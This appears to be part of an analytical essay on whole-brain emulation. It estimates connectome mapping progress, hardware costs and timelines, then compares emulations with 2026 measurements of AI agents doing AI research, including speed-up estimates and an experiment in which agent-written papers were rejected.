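The worm is hard to emulate partly because it twists as it crawls, so the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons. Randi's team also found that its signals often differ from what its wiring predicts, after stimulating neurons in the worm's head with light and measuring the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. Neurons also release chemicals, including neuropeptides, that act outside the synapses, the contact points where one neuron signals to another. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

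Work on fruit flies is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and others published a model that uses the exact wiring of a fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons, with simple rules for how each neuron responds. When they stimulated the virtual sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that real flies use to start feeding. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that the parts and their local rules are enough for emulation, at least for a simple circuit. But Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that Shiu's team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model can't fly, socialise or learn.

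Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is a senior scientist, has since connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly moves its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The company called the result the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published code for the older brain model but not for the new part that connects it to the body. Without that code, outsiders can't tell how much of the fly's behaviour comes from the brain model and how much from the software that turns the model's activity into movement.

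A newer map attracted even more attention in September 2026. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that it covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days of its release, programmers were using it to play video games. One programmer fed frames of Doom into the virtual sensory neurons and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage. Another used the map to control Mario, but the character ran into walls.

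These demonstrations provide very little evidence about emulation. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for their source code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind a demonstration of the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it was overtrained on one song and hardly used what the fly "saw" (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

### Mice and humans

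A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Software traced its roughly 120,000 neurons, but people have fully corrected the tracings of only about 1,700. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre and contains around 16,000 cells. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that pace, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work.

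Designed AI is quickly reducing the work of correcting neuron tracings. Google's PATHFINDER system learned what real neurons look like from thousands of corrected ones, so it can reject implausible tracings itself. Its developers report that it makes correction about 80 times faster, though correcting a whole human brain would still take nearly two million years of work. Another method gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so software can match separate pieces of the same cell. Schons says many experts expect to solve the correction problem soon.

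### From a wiring diagram to a person who can learn

Even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of a synapse but very little about the molecules in it, which affect what it does. In a small animal, researchers can fill in some of the missing values by stimulating neurons and recording the results. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of single neurons will never be possible in humans.

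A human emulation therefore depends on finding a way to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. Researchers would develop the method in worms, fish and flies, where they can check it against recordings, and then apply it to a human scan. Holler's team found one promising relationship in mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Nobody has yet predicted the behaviour of a whole brain this way.

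Learning is harder still. Changes in a synapse can last from less than a second to years, and the brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones. To discover the rules governing these changes, scientists would like to examine the same synapse in full molecular detail before and after an animal sleeps, but the methods that show this much detail destroy the tissue. They can instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different times. If each measurement costs $100, a million measurements cost $100 million and a hundred million cost $10 billion, and nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, so every round of experiments is slow.

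Most brain models leave out long-term learning, which avoids the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues do the same in their hardware estimates and warn that the resulting emulations couldn't form new memories.

An emulated scientist with fixed synapses might solve a short puzzle, but by the end of a research paper she would have forgotten the beginning. Language models also have fixed connections while people use them, but they can still do useful research because their input can hold hundreds of pages, any of which they can consult. A brain can hold only a little information without changing its synapses. The emulated scientist could write notes, but she would have to reread them every few minutes and would never become familiar with a new idea.

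Shulman's plan to let an emulation study for a hundred years before copying her would therefore achieve nothing. Such emulations could perhaps do the very short tasks he imagined for superorganisms, where the owner deletes each copy afterwards anyway, but they couldn't carry out a long research project.

### The price of an hour

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran the largest test so far, simulating 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At that speed, simulating one hour of brain activity would take about three to five days and 0.9 million to 1.7 million chip-hours. The simulation had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain, and the researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan.

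A better machine could do much more, and most of the cost would be for memory. Suppose a brain has 170 trillion synapses and each takes 20 bytes to describe, including the extra information needed for learning. That comes to 3.4 million gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would need 42,500 of them. If engineers can remove roughly the weakest half of the synapses without harming the person, about 20,000 would be enough. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would then cost about $40,000 an hour.

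Those chips could probably run her at up to about five times human speed, because a machine with enough memory has processing power to spare. Each hour she experiences would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled professional who costs $200 an hour.

Published estimates of memory broadly agree with this figure. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, which would come to 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human brain. Schons gives 1 to 3 petabytes and also arrives at 20,000 chips. But his chip count assumes the simplest possible neurons, while the calculation here adds learning and offsets this by removing synapses. Nobody has tested whether a realistic brain model would still work without those synapses.

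Estimates of processing power differ more. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 0.1 quadrillion operations a second, while Schons estimates 5 to 10 quadrillion. The smaller figure seems to include only neurons, while the larger seems to include synapses as well. The table shows how much the estimate for a human emulation running at human speed depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
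|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse 10,000 times a second | About 900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Update synapses only when a signal arrives, but divide each neuron into 500 parts instead of five | About 230,000 | $460,000 |
| The same with five parts per neuron and all synapses | 42,500 | $85,000 |
| The same without the weakest half of the synapses | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The lowest memory estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report | About 8,000 | $16,000 |

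The cost in the first row is so high because the chips would spend most of their time moving data, even assuming that better programming removes nine-tenths of this traffic. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second, so most updates would change nothing, and a program can skip them. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that skipping them could save a great deal, but caution that the benefit shrinks in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

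The last row shows that memory determines the cost much more than processing power does. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the processing power required was 10^15 operations a second, which about eight H100s could provide with ordinary arithmetic. Holding their lowest estimate of the memory required would take a thousand times as many chips. Their highest estimates were 15 orders of magnitude greater for processing and 12 for memory, which would rule out emulation on any foreseeable computer.

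Computers designed for the job would be cheaper than AI chips. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for three emulations at 1.6 petabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. At that price and with a five-year life, the hardware for each emulation would cost about $4,600 an hour before electricity and staff. This is far below $40,000 but still 23 times the price of the professional.

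### Why a thousand times human speed is harder

Memory also complicates Hanson's rule that an emulation's cost is proportional to her speed. Slowing her to a hundredth of human speed saves very little, because storing her synapses still takes as many memory chips. Her owner could save money by running her in short bursts and keeping her on disks the rest of the time. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 1.6 petabytes costs $32,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running her for an hour. Hanson's cheap, slow retirement is therefore still possible in principle, but the retired emulation would be switched off nearly all the time.

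Running her faster is a greater problem. Simulations usually advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange signals between steps. At a thousand times human speed, each step lasts a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, while 20,000 chips fill a large building. Signals between distant areas of a real brain often take several milliseconds, so the chips could exchange some messages less often. Even so, reaching that speed would probably require a much smaller machine that keeps its memory beside its processors.

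At five times human speed, an emulated researcher does five months of work in a calendar month, rather than the 83 years in Shulman's challenge. A six-month lead gives a rival's emulations two and a half years of working time, and most of the strategic advantages of fast thinking disappear. Emulated overseers would also lose most of the extra time that faster emulation would give them for checking a designed AI's work.

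### How much cheaper emulations could become

Shulman expected a government to run many millions of emulations on its existing server farms. At $40,000 an hour each, a million emulations would cost about $350 trillion a year, roughly three times the output of the world economy, and would need 20 billion chips. *AI 2027* forecast that the world's supply of AI computing would be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else.

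Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to be easy. The table shows what they would buy.

| Saving | Chips per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on 40 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| 100-fold | 200 | $400 | 200,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 20 | $40 | 2 million |
| 10,000-fold | 2 | $4 | 20 million |
| 100,000-fold | A fifth | $0.40 | 200 million |

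A thousandfold cut in cost would let emulations undercut skilled professionals, and a ten-thousandfold cut would again allow something like Shulman's workforce. But Hanson measured his savings from a first emulation that was more detailed than necessary, whereas the 20,000-chip estimate already assumes simple neurons, fewer synapses and updates only when signals arrive. The estimate therefore already includes some of his easy savings, and a further thousandfold cut would be harder to achieve.

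Making emulations a thousand times cheaper could be very hard. If returns to research on cheaper emulations are 0.6, the top of the plausible range inferred earlier from data on AI software, a thousandfold saving would take 100,000 times as much accumulated research. Hanson's savings would have to be much easier to achieve.

Engineers could try training a small neural network to imitate the emulation, though the result would be a designed AI rather than an emulation. The network might successfully imitate what the emulated person does in the next few seconds, but imitating how her opinions change over several years would require examples from several years of her life, at about $350 million a year.

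Cheaper hardware could reduce the cost of emulation more than better software could. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, the memory of a leading supercomputer grew about 540-fold. If the price of memory falls that fast over the next twenty years, the $40,000 hour of emulation will cost about $75. Emulations that arrive in the late 2040s might then be cheaper than skilled workers from the start, and the money that buys 40 million H100s today would buy hardware for about a million emulations. This would be the hardware overhang Shulman worried about.

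Speed would probably not improve as much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data only 1.4-fold. The millions of cheap workers in the classic picture therefore look more likely than its thousandfold speedups.

If emulation somehow arrived on today's hardware, it would add little to research at first. Suppose a project with 5,000 human researchers gets 1% of the world's AI chips. It could run 20 emulations at up to five times human speed, adding the work of up to 100 people. Humans would still do nearly all the research, so the feedback loop in Shulman's equation would hardly have begun. If each emulation needed a thousandth of the computation, the same chips could do the work of 100,000 people, and the loop would matter a great deal.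 Until then, governments and rivals would see an expensive machine that does very little useful work, much as Miller expected. Emulated clerks would also be too expensive to discourage anyone from building mediocre AI.

### When emulation might arrive

In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete mouse wiring diagram would take up to 17 years and that human correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, who considered brain emulation absurd when he read that estimate, has since changed his mind and now thinks the diagram could take about five years and $100 million.

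He expects an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

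Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse within two years. It would need a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain or some substitute for one. If a company succeeds by guessing much of the wiring from general patterns, it will have a mouse-like program rather than a copy of a particular mouse.

Even Schons's optimistic forecast for human brains may describe something less than the emulation this question assumes. Researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, so he expects the first models to be generic, without any one person's memories and personality. An employer who wants an emulated chip designer would instead need a scan of an actual chip designer. By simple extrapolation from the mouse, Schons estimates that mapping the first human brain would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions.

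Such a price would limit the number of templates more than the number of copies. If a scan costs $20 billion and a million copies each work 2,000 hours, the scan adds $10 to the cost of each hour. But nobody would pay that much to try out someone who merely seemed promising. Until scanning became far cheaper, the constant replacement of templates that Shulman imagined would have to rely on training existing emulations.

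Advanced AI could bring these dates forward, but probably not to within weeks of its arrival. Software can plan experiments and correct images quickly, but it can't make neurons mature in a day, and technicians still have to preserve the tissue, expand or slice it, stain it and photograph it. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful project would also test the whole process on mice before using it on a person. With perfect planning and a great deal of equipment, those steps might fit into six months, though more than a year seems more likely. Schons is also sceptical that AI will speed up every stage, since the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps.

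### Would brain-like AI come first?

Emulation research might produce neuromorphic AI along the way, as Salamon and Bostrom feared. The likelihood depends on which part of the work researchers finish first. A person's wiring contains her memories and skills, and is useful mainly for copying her. The rules by which neurons compute and learn are much the same in everyone, and an AI designer could use them in a network with completely different wiring.

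Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers first discover the rules in small animals, then improve scanning until it can handle larger brains. If Schons is right about the dates, ten years or more could pass between a convincing mouse emulation and a human one. Meanwhile, anyone who understood the mouse brain could try to build something larger and smarter on the same principles, without paying for a human scan.

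The learning rules might not be enough, however. Neuroscientists have known for decades that many synapses grow stronger when one neuron fires just before another, and this hasn't led to an AI that rivals the largest trained networks. Brain-inspired hardware hasn't led to one either. Intel's Hala Point system can run 1.15 billion artificial neurons, sixteen times as many as a mouse has, but nobody has used it to build an AI with a mouse's abilities. A learning rule works inside a brain that already has a suitable layout, instincts and ways to tell success from failure. An emulation gets all of these from the scan, but an AI designer would have to work them out.

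A mouse emulation that could learn would make this much easier. Researchers could remove or enlarge one region at a time and see which changes affected learning. They could also copy only its cortex, expand it a thousandfold, and connect it to an ordinary language model. Nobody knows whether such a partial emulation would work well, but it would cost much less than a human emulation and wouldn't need to resemble any person to be useful.

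The generic human brain that Schons expects also counts as neuromorphic AI on the definition used here, because it copies no particular brain. If researchers build a generic brain before they can copy a person, they will produce neuromorphic AI as an expected step towards emulation, not only by accident. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's argument, emulation was worth pursuing only if the chance of neuromorphic AI was below about 39%.

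An emulation made by averaging the wiring of ten people may not be very capable at first, because averaging their wiring doesn't average their knowledge, just as averaging ten novels doesn't produce a readable book. The builders would probably have to start with something like an infant's brain and educate it. At five times human speed, a twenty-year upbringing would take four years and cost about $1.4 billion in computing at $40,000 an hour. Once the emulation had grown up, they could copy it as easily as any other software.

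At present, ideas and tools mostly pass from AI to neuroscience. Neuroscientists use trained neural networks to trace neurons and borrow AI methods to fit their models. Designed AI advances with little help from brain scans, and a wiring diagram of a fly's brain is unlikely to change that.

It might be different in a world where emulation comes before human-level AI. If designed AI had stalled there because the field lacked some important idea, brain research would be an obvious place to find it, perhaps years before anyone could scan a human. If governments had stopped AI instead, their ban would also have to cover AI based on discoveries about mouse brains. Emulation would therefore come first only if the brain's working principles were of little use without a full copy, or if someone prevented people from using them. If people were prevented from using them, the builders of the first emulation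 that can learn would already know a good deal about how to build a designed AI.

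## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

In Shulman's model, emulated workers improve the software they run on. Nobody can observe this, but Anthropic and OpenAI now use many copies of their own AI models to write and test code for the next ones. These models are the only copyable digital workers whose effect on their own development anyone has measured, and most of the figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

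### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company rated its work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or higher, though none reached level 5.

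This figure is self-reported and comes from a new method. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records and calls the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even if the ratings are right, Claude leading 26% of the work may not speed up research very much. If each task's share of the work is also its share of the time, and the tasks Claude leads took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. To double the pace, the company would also have to do the rest about one and a half times as fast.

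Figures about code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still have to review much of that code, which has become a new bottleneck.

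OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026) bases this claim on OpenAI's own measurements. By mid-August, the company's AI agents (models that can use software and work through a task on their own) were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

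Even if a day of an agent's running time were worth as much as a researcher's day, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour, which would only about double the rate of progress by the square-root rule that Hanson cited. An agent's day is probably worth much less. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning. This is consistent with the claim to have an intern, since the definition includes human direction, but agents that need this much help can't replace the researchers who direct them.

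### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

AI does best when a program can immediately score its work. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

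Shulman's emulated engineers would have a similar job, making software like their own run more efficiently. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. A company's best engineers have presumably already removed most of the inefficiencies that were easy to fix in the code for its largest models.

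In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the results with weak supervision and those with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

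Anthropic describes this as an open-ended project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead classify it as a task that a program can score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they designed a test without such a score. They gave an agent the main question, but not the findings, from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that might mislead a model.

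Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who wrote the original paper then graded it.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

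The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly when they didn't work, and moved on to less ambitious ones. The agent working on changes in data rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had another 110 hours, but instead of starting again, it argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

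Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it also ran inadequate experiments and contributed nothing new. It also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions, and some of the experiment's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The designers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, but they are less convincing as explanations for the low scores, since the papers had basic faults, such as exceeding the conference's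 page limit, and AI reviewers had found many of the same weaknesses as the human graders.

It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on research like this. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up research without being able to write a good conference paper.

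Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what to do next without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But for another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers were taking detours at more than two-thirds of such moments.

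### Is research itself getting faster?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, questioned a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report, saying that it was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown accurate answers are hard to get. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

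METR later made its own estimate of the speed-up. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to training information, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure about that share.

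If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Some employees gave much higher estimates, up to 12 times, in informal Slack polls in October. Both could be accurate if AI makes some tasks much faster while other tasks or chip shortages limit overall progress.

The estimate could also be too high. The index covers work that is easy to check, which is where AI does best, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of the support METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

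Doubling the pace of progress falls far short of an intelligence explosion. If AI tools doubled Anthropic's pace once and then provided no further speedup, the company would make two years of progress, at the old pace, every year. If they doubled the pace again each year, it would reach 32 years of progress per year by the fifth year. A single estimate of the first doubling isn't enough to tell which of these would happen. According to McCandlish, METR thought that progress could accelerate further by default.

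### AI workers and emulated workers

AI agents resemble emulations in that a company can copy a good one as often as it likes, and every copy needs chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. But an emulation can by definition do roughly what the scanned person could do, while an agent may write excellent code and still be unable to identify which experiments are worth running.

Anthropic's figures show how large this difference might be. In August it had about 30,000 agents working at any moment on its most-used internal platform. Agents don't need rest, so this amounts to 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. Suppose the company has 2,000 human researchers and engineers, a number chosen only for illustration, and that progress follows the square-root rule. If the agents make progress 1.7 times as fast, they contribute as much as 3,800 additional people would. Each agent-workday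 is then worth about 4% of a human one. A million agents would therefore contribute much less than the million emulated researchers in Shulman's challenge.

Agents need much less hardware than emulations for the same work, though. An emulation on today's hardware might need 20,000 chips and do the work of up to five people. If a copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. At 4% of one person's work each, they would do the work of 50 to 100 people. People would therefore use agents rather than emulations for tasks that agents can do.

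Emulations could still be useful for the tasks that agents can't do. If a tenth of research consists of judgments that only a person can make, adding agents can't make research more than ten times as fast. Emulated researchers who made those judgments five times as fast would raise the limit to fifty times. An emulated research director would cost around $40,000 an hour, but a company with tens of thousands of agents waiting for decisions might pay that. OpenAI already has researchers who each use more than $7,000 worth of AI a day.

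An emulated person would have to be able to learn. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues followed explicit instructions less and less as their runs went on, apparently in part because their software kept shortening the record of their earlier work. An ordinary person would be much better at remembering instructions for a week, but an emulation whose synapses couldn't change would do even worse than the agents.

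Agents are also easier to upgrade, because a company can switch all of them to its next model. If agents eventually acquire good judgment, emulations will lose their main advantage, and it would be hard to improve them enough to keep up.

### What the record says about the 2008 debate

Without help from emulations, human researchers have designed AI systems that now do much of the engineering in AI research and help to build their successors. This supports Shulman's view that digital workers can speed up their own improvement. It only partly supports the stronger premise that people can design an AI that is better than they are at AI research. Claude is far better than a skilled human at some tasks scored by a fixed metric, but the evidence suggests that skilled humans are better at open-ended research.

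Nobody has yet tested whether one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world. METR studied a single company, and OpenAI describes similar changes in how its own researchers work. If several companies double their pace at about the same time, none of them gains much of a lead. McCandlish withheld details on the assumption that rivals could use them. That assumption is closer to Hanson's picture, in which competitors can copy improvements, than to Yudkowsky's extreme case, in which an improvement to one system is useless to another. But if rivals can use the details, the leader also has a reason to keep them secret, as Shulman expected.

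Nobody has tested a fully closed loop either. In such a loop, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Kirgis and colleagues tried one small step towards this by asking Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions and tools their agents used. The model made broad changes based on a single example and didn't fix the underlying problems. Both companies still have people in the loop and have been increasing their computing power, so nobody has seen whether software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

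A company might be able to automate part of AI research by rewarding agents for papers that AI reviewers rate highly, which would make judging research another task with a score. The AI reviewers in the agents' own review process never accepted the agents' papers, but both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything. One of the external AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

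### If advanced AI develops emulation

Designed AI is so far ahead of brain emulation that AI is now more likely to help people develop emulation than emulations are to invent AI, so the original question may no longer arise. An AI that can solve the remaining problems of brain emulation can probably also do a great deal of AI research, and software experiments are much faster than work on brain tissue. Even with very advanced AI, the first human emulation would probably take more than a year. If an intelligence explosion is possible and nobody prevents it, it would probably happen first.

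The question still applies if people stop improving AI at that point and use the existing AI to develop emulation. The emulated researchers would start with an advanced AI, its training methods and a record of what had worked, so they would have much less left to invent than those in Shulman's scenario. An explosion would be easier to start than in his scenario, and the main obstacle would be the decision to hold AI back.

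The halt would have to last for the whole emulation project. If it has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it has about a 35% chance of lasting one year and a 12% chance of lasting two. If the monthly chance of collapse is 3%, those figures are about 69% and 48%.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a halt would have to cover computing power as well as particular models. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because of a possible cyber risk. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%, but work that researchers moved to other models offset about 85% of the drop. If governments banned only the most capable systems, companies could use the same chips to look for better methods on smaller models.

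During such a halt, emulations would be too expensive to add much ordinary labour, so they might mainly serve as overseers who help decide whether to resume. A few faithful copies of trusted people might be enough.

AI progress might also stall without a ban if AI keeps getting better at engineering but never learns to choose good research questions. People could still use it to correct brain images and build models, while human scientists supplied the judgment that emulation research needs. The first emulated researchers would have that judgment too. Each could direct thousands of AI agents, and their most valuable project might be to work out how to give the agents judgment of their own. Emulation would matter much more in this case than if AI could already do research alone, because it could supply the judgment AI needs to improve itself.
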